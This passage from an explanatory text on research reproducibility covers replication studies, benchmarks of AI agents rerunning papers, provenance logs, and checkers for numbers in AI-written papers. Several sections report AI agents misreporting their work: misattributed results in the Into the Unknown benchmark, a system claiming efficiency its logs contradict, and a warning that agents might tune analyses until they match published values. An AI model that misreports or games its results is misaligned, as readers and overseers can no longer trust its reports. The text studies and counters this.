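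- a command that runs the scripts in the right order and regenerates each table and figure.

The software environment is easy to overlook. R, a programming language for statistics, changed the way it draws random samples in version 3.6.0. A script that analyzes a random subset of participants may therefore pick different people in older and newer versions, even if the author fixed the starting point of the random numbers. A reader using a different version from the author's could get a slightly different result and not know whether the problem was in the paper or in their own setup.

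Suppose Table 2 of a paper reports that a training program raised wages by 4.1%. To check this in an ordinary paper, a reader has to obtain the data, work out from the methods section which workers the authors excluded, and write the regression again. If the paper is executable, the reader runs the command and compares the new Table 2 with the printed one. If they match, the result is computationally reproducible, meaning that the same data and analysis give the same result.

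### From executable articles to replication packages

In 2020 the journal eLife introduced executable articles, in which readers could open the code behind a figure in their browser, change it and run it again. CODECHECK, an initiative by Stephen Eglen and Daniel Nüst, leaves the article as it is and has an independent checker run the code. The authors provide their data, their code and a list of the output files that matter. The checker compares the outputs with the paper and publishes a certificate describing what happened, but doesn't have to judge whether the analysis makes sense.

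In 2020, Eglen used this process on the Imperial College London epidemic model that had influenced Britain's first lockdown. Critics had attacked the quality of the model's code and doubted that anyone could reproduce its results. Eglen addressed the doubt about reproducibility by obtaining results close to those in the college's report. He did not check whether the model's assumptions about the virus were right.

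CODECHECK relies largely on volunteers and has covered only a tiny part of the literature. Replication packages are simpler and much more widely used. A replication package is a folder of data, code and instructions that authors deposit when a journal accepts their paper. Some journals employ a data editor who runs the package before publication. Brodeur and colleagues (2026) found in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* that the share of papers in 12 leading journals with a package rose from 59% in 2014 to about 90% in 2021–2023.

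Nearly all the packages that Brodeur and colleagues examined contained cleaned data and the code that turns it into results, but only about 30% also contained the raw data and the code that cleans it. If an author accidentally deleted 200 people while cleaning the data, rerunning a package that starts from the cleaned data would reproduce the published table without revealing the mistake.

### How SCORE tested 600 papers

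DARPA, the American defense research agency, funded the SCORE program (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence) to develop automated measures of how far to trust a published claim. Testing these measures required knowing which claims held up, so hundreds of researchers checked claims by hand. Nature published the results in April 2026.

*Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) examined a stratified random sample of 600 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals, covering business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. Each paper had a statistically significant result that supported a claim in its abstract. The team looked for the data in each paper, in online repositories and on its authors' websites, then emailed the corresponding author for anything missing.

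The SCORE team usually failed to get the data. The version that Nature published, *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, reports that authors made data available for 144 of the 600 papers (24.0%). For 38 others, the team found the original source, such as a public survey, and could try to rebuild the authors' data set from it.

Analysts then repeated the analyses and sorted each claim into one of three groups. A claim was precisely reproducible if every statistic they checked, such as the sample size, the effect and the p-value, matched the paper. It was approximately reproducible if every statistic was within 15% of the published value and the p-value was within 0.05. Otherwise it counted as not reproduced. In papers with several claims, each claim counted as a fraction of a paper.

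Of the 143 papers assessed, 76.6 (53.6%) were precisely reproducible, and 105.0 (73.5%) were at least approximately so. The second group includes some results that a reader might not accept as a match. For example, in a large sample, a test statistic of 2.05 gives p = 0.04, and one of 1.75 gives p = 0.08. The statistics are within 15% of each other and the p-values differ by 0.04, so the claim would count as approximately reproduced even though the effect is no longer significant. When several teams had tried the same claim, Miske and colleagues also kept the most favorable outcome.

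The 105 papers are 17.5% of the original 600. This figure measures how often an outsider could confirm a published result with the effort SCORE put in. It is a poor estimate of how often papers report their results accurately, since many of the other papers might have reproduced if their data had been available. The 73.5% figure is a better estimate of accuracy, but it may be too high for the literature as a whole if authors who share their data also tend to keep better records.

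### Sharing code and sharing data

Miske and colleagues' accepted manuscript breaks the results down further, though its totals differ from the published ones by a few papers. The reproduction rate depended heavily on what the analysts had to work with.

| Analysts had | Papers | At least approximately reproduced | Precisely reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| the authors' data and code | 83.2 | 88.1% | 75.0% |
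| the authors' data only | 22.1 | 72.9% | 43.2% |
| source data only | 39.7 | 38.1% | 11.0% |

Without the code, analysts had to write their own from the paper's description. A methods section might list income as a control but not specify whether the analysis used its logarithm, or how it treated people who left the question blank. Such choices can change a result slightly, which may be why missing code made more difference to precise matches than to approximate ones. Analysts who also have to rebuild the data must make many more such guesses.

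The table doesn't prove that sharing code raises reproducibility, because authors who share it may be more careful to begin with. The group with data but no code is also small, and its 95% confidence interval for at least approximate reproduction runs from 55% to 89%.

When analysts had both data and code, they could reproduce 62.6% of the papers by doing little more than running the code. An executable paper ideally works this way, with c′, the effort of a check in the new form, close to zero. The team obtained both data and code for 122 papers. If the same rate held for all of them, about 76 of the 600 papers, or 13%, would be this easy to reproduce.

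Political science and economics did better than the other fields, mainly because their authors shared more.

| Field | Data available from authors | At least approximately reproduced | Precisely reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political science | 54.1% | 82.8% | 65.1% |
| Economics | 39.2% | 72.5% | 67.2% |
| Business, education, psychology and sociology | 14.5% | 65.4% | 38.2% |

Data availability varied widely within these broad categories. Data were available for 5% of public administration papers, against 69% in the rest of the political science category, and for 10% of finance papers, against 51% in the rest of economics. Education had the lowest rate of the six main fields, 2.9%.

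Journal policies may explain much of this. Authors' data were available for 16.0% of papers in journals without a sharing policy. In journals that required data, or data and code, or also checked the results themselves, they were available for 66.2% to 100% of papers. Among the papers that analysts tried to reproduce, 40.3% were precisely reproducible in journals without a policy and 65.0% to 71.9% in journals with one. Miske and colleagues call this second comparison only suggestive. They also point out that a burdensome policy could backfire if authors comply by uploading files that nobody else can use.

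Between 2018 and mid-2025, the share of the 62 journals that required authors to share data rose from 27.4% to 51.6%, and the share that ran their own reproducibility checks rose from 3.2% to 19.4%.

A failed rerun doesn't prove that the paper contains an error. The analyst may have had a different version of the data or software, made a mistake, or given up too early. Miske and colleagues counted seven papers as failures because the analysts found the materials insufficient after starting work. In such cases the reader doesn't know whether the published result is accurate.

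### Recent papers in journals that require code

Brodeur and colleagues give an idea of what sharing policies can achieve. Their project, led by the Institute for Replication, examined 79 economics and 31 political science papers published in 12 journals in 2022 and 2023. All the journals required authors to share data and code, and most had a data editor. About 85% of the results were computationally reproducible. For the rest, some of the data or code was missing, the code didn't run, or it gave inconsistent results.

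Many of the teams worked at "replication games", one-day events where researchers from the same subfield examine a paper together after several weeks of preparation. Teams could correct file paths and install missing packages without recording a failure. They often chose a paper from a short list, and papers with public data were overrepresented. Brodeur and colleagues therefore describe their sample as highly selective and say the 85% may be an optimistic upper bound.

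The 85% is close to the 88.1% that SCORE found for older papers with both data and code, although the two projects used different criteria. The improvement in economics and political science may therefore come mostly from more authors sharing usable packages, rather than from shared packages working better than before.

Thorough checks, which included testing other ways to analyze the data, still took the teams an average of 13 active days per paper. The standard deviation was 24 days, so a few papers took far longer than the rest.

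### When the code runs and the analysis is wrong

An obvious objection to executable papers is that rerunning the code reproduces its mistakes. If an author's script counts missing incomes as zero, everyone who runs it will get the same wrong answer.

Such mistakes are common. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, 2024), an earlier version of the same project, reports coding errors in about 25% of 110 papers, excluding minor problems such as missing packages. More than 85% of the results in those papers were reproducible, so at least some papers with coding errors must have passed the rerun.

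*Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, reported that countries with public debt above 90% of GDP had an average growth rate of −0.1%. Thomas Herndon, then a graduate student, could not reproduce this from public data and asked Reinhart and Rogoff for their spreadsheet. In it, he found that a formula meant to average 20 countries left out the first five in alphabetical order. Herndon and his co-authors, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin, calculated a growth rate of 2.2%.

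Anyone who recalculated the spreadsheet would have got −0.1% again, but Herndon needed it to find out why his answer was different. Publishing code lets other people find the line where an analysis goes wrong, though someone still has to read that line and compare it with the paper.

The formula error accounted for only about 0.3 percentage points of the difference. Most of the rest came from leaving out some years of data and from giving each country equal weight, however many years of high debt it had. The weighting was a choice about how to analyze the data. Such choices can be defensible, and a rerun repeats them without testing alternatives.

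### Other analyses of the same data

A result is robust if other defensible analyses of the same data give a similar answer. Brodeur and colleagues tested robustness by changing parts of the original analyses. Of the estimates that were originally significant, 72% remained significant in the same direction. The rate was 78% when teams changed the control variables, 64% when they changed the sample, for instance by excluding outliers, and 45% when they changed how they measured the outcome.

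Only three of the original papers with significant results lost all of them, so usually some estimates in a paper held up and others did not. The teams could choose which tests to run, and more experienced teams found lower robustness, possibly because they were better at finding weak points. If so, the true robustness rate for the whole sample would be below 72%.

In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel and colleagues (2026) chose one claim from each of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. They sent each claim and its original data to at least five analysts, who independently decided how to test it. The 457 analysts produced 504 reanalyses.

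Of these, 74% supported the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found an effect in the opposite direction. Effect sizes agreed less well. Aczel and colleagues converted them to Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 of the original d, and 57% came within 0.20.

All the analysts supported the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims, and more than half did for 80. If every analyst had the same independent 74% chance of supporting the original conclusion, five analysts would all support it only 22% of the time (0.74⁵). The observed 34% is higher, which suggests that some claims hold up under almost any reasonable analysis, while others depend heavily on the analyst. Support was unanimous for 47% of claims from experiments and 27% of those from observational studies,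 probably because analysts have fewer decisions to make when the researchers controlled how the data were generated.

Some of the disagreement could come from poor reanalyses rather than equally good alternatives. However, analysts who rated themselves as experts agreed with the original authors about as often as the others did, and peer evaluations of a subset of the reanalyses did not suggest that bad statistical practice was the cause. The analysts had also seen the published studies, which may have drawn some towards the original method, while others may have wanted to find something new.

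Preregistration would not remove this kind of variation because, as Aczel and colleagues point out, registering an analysis does not make it the right one. An executable paper is more useful because a reader can change one line, such as the rule for excluding outliers, and rerun the analysis. A program can also run hundreds of combinations of such choices overnight, although somebody has to decide which are reasonable.

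### New data

A result is replicable if new data on the same question lead to a similar answer. The data in an executable paper may come from an unusual sample or show a pattern that arose by chance, and reanalyzing the same data cannot establish whether either is the case.

Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tried to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018, using either new data or existing data that the original authors had not analyzed. They found a significant effect in the original direction for 151 claims (55.1%). The rate was 49.3% when each paper was counted once. For another 9.7% of the papers, the replications found a significant effect with a different pattern from the original.

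The effects were also smaller in the replications, where the median correlation was r = 0.10, compared with r = 0.25 in the original studies. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one variable that is associated with the other, which fell from about 6% to 1%. Some decline was inevitable, because the researchers selected only positive results and a significance threshold favors studies that happened to overestimate the effect.

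The replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect effects of the original size, but less power to detect the smaller effects they found. A study with 545 participants, the median for the replications, detects a true correlation of 0.25 almost every time but one of 0.10 only about 65% of the time. Some failed replications may therefore have missed real effects that are much smaller than the original papers reported.

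The success rate also depends on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 definitions, which gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The lowest rate came from requiring the replication's confidence interval to contain the original effect. The highest came from pooling the original and new data and testing whether the combined result was significant, so the original data counted towards the replication's success. Rates also varied between fields, from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but the education figure comes from only 13 papers and the differences could be due to chance.

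Even a successful replication can repeat a flaw in the original design. If people with higher incomes are more likely to take a vitamin and are also healthier for other reasons, study after study may find that vitamin users are healthier, even if the vitamin has no effect.

### A hundred papers

Applying these rates to a batch of 100 papers shows how they combine. The calculation is only illustrative because the studies used different samples and criteria.

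| Stage | Rate | Papers left |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts obtain data and assess the paper | 143 of 600 | 24 |
| The result reproduces at least approximately | 73.5% | 17.5 |
| All reanalysts reach the original conclusion | 34% | 6 |
| New data give a significant result in the same direction | 49.3% | 3 |

The step from reproduction to robustness is more realistic than it may seem, because Aczel and colleagues excluded studies whose results they could not reproduce. The last step is probably unrealistic, because it assumes that robust findings replicate no more often than others. A finding that holds up in five independent analyses is likely to be stronger than average.

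The other 97 papers are not necessarily wrong. Replication doesn't require the original data, so if Tyner and colleagues' rate applied to the whole batch, about 49 of the 100 papers would replicate, most of them among the 76 that nobody could assess by reanalyzing the data. The main loss in the table comes at the first step, and authors and journals could prevent that loss more easily than the others.

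### AI agents that rerun papers

Much of the work in these projects is routine, such as installing old software, repairing file paths and finding the script that produces Table 3. AI agents can now do a good deal of it. Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) tested this in *CORE-Bench*, which uses 90 papers from computer science, social science and medicine. At the hardest level, an agent receives a paper's code and data without instructions for running them. It has to install the right software, run the right script and answer questions about the results. The best agent in the original test used OpenAI's GPT-4o and completed 21% of these tasks.

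In December 2025, Kapoor reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 78% with Anthropic's Claude Code, and 95% after he and his colleagues corrected errors in the grading. The same model had scored 42% with the benchmark's own agent software, so much of the improvement came from changing the agent software.

The benchmark uses only papers whose code is known to run, so a high score shows that agents can do the easier part of what SCORE's analysts did. It does not show how well agents can rebuild a missing data set or write the analysis from its description in the paper.

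*PaperBench*, which Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025, tests the harder task of reproducing a paper without the authors' code. Agents receive 20 machine learning papers, write all the code and run the experiments. The original authors helped divide the work into 8,316 separately graded requirements. The best agent in the first tests, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, achieved a weighted score of 21.0%. On a subset of three papers, doctoral students in machine learning reached 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1. A 12-hour attempt at one paper with o1 cost about $400, and AI grading added $66. These scores are for models from 2024 and early 2025, and are a poor guide to what newer ones can do.

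Even $466 is cheap compared with 13 days of a research team's time, but Brodeur's teams also looked for mistakes in the code and tested other analyses. In a separate experiment, Brodeur and his co-authors randomly assigned 288 researchers to teams that worked without AI, worked with an AI assistant, or let the AI do most of the work. The AI-led teams reproduced far fewer results and found fewer major errors than the teams without AI. The experiment used 2024 chatbots, which were much less capable of running code on their own than current agents.

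A more capable agent that can see the published number may also keep changing its exclusions and settings until its result matches, especially if its instructions define success as a match. A wrong number could then pass as reproduced. The organizer can prevent this by removing the results from the agent's copy of the paper and comparing them with the agent's answer only after it is submitted, just as a held-out test set hides the labels. Logs of every attempt would also let a reader see how many analyses the agent tried.

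### What readers cannot rerun

Some authors cannot share their data. Medical records can identify patients even with names removed, and companies rarely let researchers publish customers' transactions. Eleven economics papers among SCORE's 600 had restricted data that other researchers might have obtained by applying for access. Miske and colleagues did not pursue access and counted the data as unavailable.

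Others can check such work in several ways, but none is as simple as downloading a folder. A secure data center can let an approved outsider run the analysis without taking the data away. Authors can publish anonymized data, or an intermediate file that leaves out the sensitive details but still lets others check the later steps. They can also create synthetic data that give the same statistics without describing any real person. Readers can use these to test the code, but they have to trust whoever made them that the statistics match those of the real data. If the data belong to a company, the authors can explain how they got permission so that others can apply too.

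A large training run can be too expensive to repeat even when its data and code are public. At $3 per GPU-hour, for example, repeating an experiment that used 10,000 GPU-hours would cost $30,000. Publishing the trained model lets readers repeat its tests for much less, but it does not let them confirm that the training described in the paper produced the model. Training also involves randomness, so authors need to report how much the score varies between runs. Otherwise, a reader who gets a different score cannot tell normal variation from a failed reproduction.

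In laboratory sciences, the code usually starts from a file of measurements. A reader can rerun it and confirm that a drug slowed the growth of cancer cells by 30% in the recorded data. But if a technician swapped two samples or a contaminated culture grew more slowly, the wrong numbers are already in the file, and the reader would have to grow the cells again to find out.

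## Provenance logs and the numbers in AI-written papers

An executable paper regenerates its results with one command, which works well when a few scripts produce the whole paper. But an AI research agent may run hundreds of experiments, change its code between them and write up only some of them. To check a number in such a paper, the reader first has to find out which run produced it. A provenance log records this as the work happens.

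### What a provenance log records

PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, describes where a result came from in terms of entities (such as data sets, scripts and result files), activities (such as a training run) and agents (the people or programs responsible). A PROV log might record that run 17 used version 3 of a script and a particular data file to produce a table of results. Each item has its own identifier, so a reader can trace the table back to the run and the exact version of the script it used.

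Calls to a language model need a more detailed log. Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues (2026), in *Inspectable AI for Science*, recommend recording the model's name and version, its settings, every prompt and output, and the edits people made afterwards. In their demonstration, a small Llama 3.1 model helped to organize notes for a literature review. The log has to include the outputs because repeating a call with the same prompt and settings might not reproduce the original text.

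Binkyte and colleagues packaged all this as an RO-Crate, a standard way to bundle research files with a description that software can read. The description uses a shared vocabulary, so a program can identify the data, script and output files without prior information about the project.

### What a hash proves

A log is useful only if the files it points to are still the ones the authors used. Readers can check this with a cryptographic hash. SHA-256, a common type, turns a file of any size into a code of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single digit in the file gives a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code. The authors put each file's hash in the log, and a reader who downloads the file can compute its hash and compare the two.

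A match proves that the file has not changed since someone computed the hash, but not that the file is right. If a script averages the wrong column, the hash of its output will still match. A match also does not prove that the log is complete, because a researcher who ran an experiment 50 times can hash one result and leave out the other 49. An author who alters a file before publication can compute a new hash, so readers need a copy of the hash from an earlier date, for instance in a public registry.

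Zhou and Yu (2026), in *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing*, describe a project that hashed its protocols, scripts and data and used a program to recompute the hashes. In one part of the project, 59 of 64 registered items matched. An earlier check failed because time stamps inside a file kept the hashes from agreeing. A mismatch is therefore a reason to look at the file but not proof of tampering.

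Authors can also publish the hash of a file they need to keep private. Binkyte and colleagues did this with the transcripts of their model calls, which would have revealed the text of a paper under anonymous review. If they release the transcripts later, readers can use the hash to confirm that they are the originals. A hash can expose short or predictable text, because anyone can hash guesses until one matches. For this reason, Zhou and Yu did not publish a hash of their list of sensitive words.

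### Following a number back to its run

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, give an example from a paper by an AI agent, which states that an entropy rises to 0.8749 bits at a setting of 4.0. A reader could trace the number as follows:

1. Search the agent's result files for values that round to 0.8749. There are two.
2. Read their labels. One value, 0.87487, has the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", which is the quantity in the sentence.
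3. Find the run that wrote this file, and confirm that its settings match the case the sentence describes.
4. Look up the version of the code and the hash of the input data for that run, and rerun it if there is still doubt.

The first two steps need only the result files, but the last two need a log that ties each file to a run.

Another paper in the study reports a result of 0.1000 for a method that encodes raw sensor data. The value appears 24 times in the agent's files, but the closest match is a configuration setting chosen before the run. People who examined the files concluded that the number did not come from the result it was supposed to describe.

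### Misattributed numbers in papers by nine AI agents

Both examples come from Into the Unknown, a 2026 benchmark in which nine AI agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent papers in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. The 135 submissions each included the agent's working folder. The benchmark's judge, GPT-6 Astra, passed only 21 of them on research integrity.

The judge's detailed verdicts suggest that such failures are typically inaccurate reports of work the agent did, though Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that commentators tend to describe them as fabrication. Submissions failed 52% of the checks on whether the paper matched the code and 38% of those on whether its numbers were traceable, but only about 1% of the checks for results written directly into the code. In typical cases, a paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, or ten repetitions when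 the agent had run nine.

The researchers then labeled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors, which left 211 reported results. The files supported 158 of them. Of the other 53, six did not appear in the files at all, and 47 (89%) were real values from the files attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run. The sample overrepresented numbers that an automatic checker could trace, and correcting for this lowers the 89% to 81%.

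| What the paper reported | What the value was in the agent's files |
|---|---|
| an error of 0.045 for the proposed encoder | a standard deviation from a different experiment |
| a score of 0.9992 for the proposed method | the score of the baseline |
| an average error over three runs | the error from a single run |
| an error of 0.144 for one model | the error of another model |
| a multiplier of 1.57 | the duration of a step, 1.57 seconds |

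Even the six missing numbers may not be made up. Some came from earlier literature, and the agents seem to have calculated others while writing and not saved them.

A misattributed number can mislead a reader as badly as an invented one. But it has a different remedy, because better record-keeping can prevent an agent from mixing up its results.

### Why the right value can have the wrong source

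The obvious automatic test is to search the agent's files for each number in the paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that this test accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. The test can't reject a misattributed number, because such a number is by definition somewhere in the files.

The test also accepts many wrong numbers because the files are so large. Suppose they contain 20,000 values spread evenly between 0 and 1. There are about 10,000 possible values with four decimal places, so the chance that an invented one matches at least one entry is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000, or about 86%. When the researchers shifted the last digit of real numbers, 88% of the altered values matched at least one entry.

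They therefore built a stricter checker, which also compares the words around each number:

1. It extracts a number from the paper along with the surrounding text or, in a table, the row label, column heading and caption.
2. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the same value. It ignores large blocks of raw data, the agent's code and notes, and the paper itself.
3. It scores how well the words in each entry's label and file path match the words around the number.
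4. It repeats the search with up to ten decoys, which are the same number with a slightly different ending.
5. It certifies the number if the score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's score.

The score in step 3 is

s = (shared words) / √(all distinct words × words in the paper's context).

For example, suppose the context has ten distinct words, the entry has six, and they share three. Together they have 13 distinct words, so the score is 3/√(13 × 10), or about 0.26. If they shared only one word, they would have 15 distinct words together, and the score would be 1/√(15 × 10), or about 0.08, which is too low to pass. In the examples above, the entropy of 0.8749 scored 0.38 and passed, while the 0.1000 scored 0.11 and failed.

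The researchers also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence the human labelers saw and asked it to judge each number. The table shows how many of the 211 results each method accepted.

| Method | Supported numbers accepted (of 158) | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Value appears in the files | 158 | 50 |
| Strict checker | 78 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 150 | 19 |

Of the 85 numbers that the strict checker certified, 78 were traceable, a precision of 92% (95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). On submissions that the researchers had set aside until the checker was final, 27 of the 29 certified numbers were traceable. Its recall on those submissions was 34% after correcting for the oversampling of certified numbers, so it missed about two thirds of the numbers that people could trace.

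The language model found almost all the supported numbers but accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. The two methods work better together. Both accepted 52 of the 129 results that the researchers had not used for tuning, and 51 of those 52 were traceable. The checker could therefore certify what it can, and the language model could help sort the rest for people to review.

### What an uncertified number means

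Most of the numbers the checker does not certify are traceable. On the held-out submissions, it certified 23% of the results, and about 57% of the rest were traceable. At these rates, a paper with 100 results would have 77 uncertified, of which about 44 would be traceable and 33 would not. A reader who treated all 77 as false would wrongly reject the 44 traceable ones.

The checker often fails to certify a number because of how the agent labeled its files or how the paper describes the result. Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker missed. For 13, it found the right entry, but the score fell just short, typically because the sentence reported several numbers and the extra words weakened the match. For six, the files held many similar results with similar labels, so a decoy scored as well as the real value. For the other 18, an unrelated entry, such as a line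 in a log, scored higher than the right one.

About two thirds of all the numbers in these papers are traceable, and the share is slightly lower for uncertified numbers. This is a reason for people to check uncertified numbers first, but it is far too weak to support an accusation of misconduct.

The checker also processed 99 of the 135 submissions. It certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers (based on only four submissions) and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% in those of the other seven agents. Claude Opus 5.5 was at 14%, although the benchmark's judge had rated its integrity almost as highly as Sol's. The judge checked only a few headline numbers in each paper, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that Opus reported these correctly and was less careful with the rest.

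OpenAI's models did best according to a judge that is itself an OpenAI model. When the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the submissions, it also ranked OpenAI's agents first. But it passed 12 of the 30, while the official judge had passed six, so the pass rate depends heavily on the judge.

All of this comes from one benchmark, and both people who labeled the numbers were on the research team. They agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers they both labeled, after one of them corrected four labels that broke the written rules.

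### Writing papers from the log

Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that agents could avoid most misattribution by inserting values from result files instead of retyping them. The draft would then refer to a specific entry in a result file, and a program would fill in the number. An agent could still refer to the wrong entry, but a reader could find the mistake by checking the reference instead of searching the whole folder.

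XCIENTIST, an AI research system, keeps this kind of record throughout a project. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* that it links sources, methods and test conditions in a graph and specifies which files each stage must produce. They compared it with three other systems on three research tasks, looking for claims that contradicted the records or had no record. XCIENTIST's rate of such claims was between 3.6% and 16.7%, lower than the other systems' in every comparison, mostly because fewer of its claims lacked records. This is good evidence that XCIENTIST keeps better records, but much weaker evidence that it makes fewer false claims.

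Zhou and Yu's project also inserts numbers by script, and keeps an index that links each registered claim to its evidence. All 167 claims had at least one piece of evidence attached, but when an auditor examined a random sample of 30, only 10 had sufficient evidence. With so small a sample, the share of all claims with sufficient evidence could be anywhere from about 19% to 51%. Somebody still has to judge whether the evidence is sufficient, even after a program has confirmed that the links exist.

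### Kosmos and its linked statements

Kosmos, an AI system that Edison Scientific introduced in 2025, cites a source for every statement in its reports. The source is either a publication or a Jupyter notebook, a document that holds code together with its output. The user supplies a data set and a research goal, and Kosmos runs data analyses and literature searches in parallel for up to 12 hours, sharing the findings through a common record. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that the system executes an average of 42,000 lines of code and reads an average of 1,500 papers per run.

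Mitchener and colleagues asked expert scientists to check 102 statements from three reports. The experts marked a statement as supported if they could reproduce it with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Type of statement | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature review | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
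| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Synthesis statements, which interpret the data and literature together, were accurate 57.9% of the time, a much lower rate than the others. With only 19 of them, the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Edison Scientific's *Announcing Kosmos* states that 79.4% of the system's "conclusions" are accurate, but that figure includes statements that only report an analysis or describe a paper. The 57.9% is the more relevant measure of how often Kosmos interprets evidence correctly.

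A link helps less with synthesis, because the code and papers can all be sound while the inference from them is wrong. In one run, Kosmos analyzed the chemicals in the brains of cooled mice. Its results closely matched those of an unpublished human analysis, and both concluded that the cooled brains were recycling certain molecules. Kosmos also tried to rule out that the brains were making these molecules from scratch. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data could not settle this, because they showed the amount of each chemical at one moment, not how fast the brain was producing it. A reader who followed the link would find a working analysis and would need some knowledge of biochemistry to see the problem.

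The experts did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. This kept them from accepting its reasoning uncritically, but it also means the audit measured the accuracy of the statements and not whether the links make the statements quicker to check.

#### An outside audit

In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) tested three hypotheses about radiation biology that Kosmos had generated. They asked whether the genes Kosmos chose predicted the outcome better than randomly chosen genes.

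The first hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA repair genes respond more strongly to radiation. The data covered only four cell lines, and the correlation was −0.40, in the opposite direction to the hypothesis. About 76% of random sets of five genes gave a correlation at least as strong in either direction. Chance alone would produce about the same share, since 18 of the 24 possible orderings of four items (75%) give a rank correlation of at least 0.4 in size. Nusrat and Nusrat judged the hypothesis false.

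The second hypothesis was that two genes might predict how breast cancer cells respond. One, OGT, did no better than many random genes. The other, CDO1, had a correlation of 0.70, which only 0.39% of random genes matched. Nusrat and Nusrat counted this as a well-supported discovery. The third hypothesis was that a set of 12 genes might predict whether prostate cancer returns. The set beat most random sets on one measure but not on another, so they called it uncertain.

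The CDO1 result may be weaker than it looks, because Nusrat and Nusrat tested it on the same data that Kosmos had used. About one gene in 256 correlates this strongly by chance, so the result would be unsurprising if Kosmos had picked CDO1 as the best of several hundred candidates. A provenance log helps here because Kosmos's notebooks should show how many genes it tried, though confirming the result would still take new data.

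### Measuring how long a claim takes to check

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that developers should test whether people can check the individual claims in AI-written reports. They propose four measures:

- Provenance coverage is the share of claims that a reader can trace all the way back to a source.
- Provenance soundness is the share of citations whose source really supports the claim.
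- Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses.
- Audit effort is the average number of minutes an expert needs to check a claim, given the claim, its links and the cited sources.

In one example, a report makes three claims about a technique for improving the accuracy of language models. Only one has a complete trail, so coverage is 0.33. One of the four citations supports its claim, so soundness is 0.25. The report leaves out the conflicts in the evidence, so transparency is zero.

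Of the four measures, audit effort matters most to the argument about checking time, because it captures the human part of c′ + f, the time needed to check a result in its new form and confirm that it matches the claim. A log could score perfectly on coverage and still save no time, for example if every link led to a 100-page file. The other three measures mostly help explain why auditing is slow. Soundness also depends on a person or AI system correctly judging whether a source supports a claim.

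Rasheed and colleagues propose measuring audit effort in studies with experts. As a quick substitute, they suggest counting the steps and sources in a claim's trail. This count could be misleading, since a trail with one large, vague step is short but hard to check. Developers who optimized for the count would have a reason to merge many small steps into a few obscure ones.

They call a system auditable if checking a claim takes much less effort than producing it. Taken literally, a report that an AI system wrote in five minutes would be auditable only if people could check it in well under five minutes. A more useful test would compare how long experts take to check the same claims with and without the log, and how many errors they find.

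Rasheed and colleagues argue that ordinary logs, which some developers consider sufficient, record what a system did but not why it drew a conclusion. They cite the AI Scientist, a system that writes research papers. It reported more efficient training, although its own experiments had used 23% more computation and taken 18% longer. Evaluators could see from the logs what had run, but they needed hours to reconstruct how the system had arrived at the claim.

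### Blueprints

Ma proposes recording this reasoning in a "blueprint", a graph that accompanies the paper. Its main items are claims, evidence and assumptions, and its links show which items support, expand or contradict others. A reviewer who doubts one claim can look at its immediate support without reading the whole paper, and several reviewers can work on different parts at once.

Ma has built a working prototype. People edit the graph in a browser, and AI agents edit the same file with typed commands. Each item has a status. A piece of evidence, for example, can be "missing", "cited" or "verified". A reviewer can attach an objection to a particular claim, and the author then has to answer it or change the claim's status. About a dozen automatic rules check for structural problems. For example, the program warns if an author marks a claim as supported but links nothing to it, or if two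 claims support each other.

These rules check an argument's structure, not its content. Every claim in Zhou and Yu's index would pass the test of having something linked to it, but only a third of the sampled claims had enough evidence. Ma acknowledges that a blueprint, like a paper, could be plausible but false. The advantage of a blueprint is that its author has to commit to specific links, which a reviewer can challenge one at a time.

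Dividing an argument into parts is also difficult. Some conclusions depend on several premises together, so the prototype has a "synthesis" item where the author explains the combined argument in prose. Ma's own paper needs one for its argument about journals' filters, because easier production weakens the filters only if checking has not become easier to the same degree. Ma warns that authors can misuse synthesis items to hide reasoning they should have broken down. Kosmos was also least accurate in its synthesis statements, so the part of an argument that is hardest to divide may also need the most checking.

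Nobody has yet shown that blueprints reduce the work of checking. Ma calls the claim a hypothesis and proposes to measure how long authors take to make a blueprint, how long reviewers take to use one, and how many errors reviewers find with a blueprint compared with a prose paper.

### Logs that are too long to read

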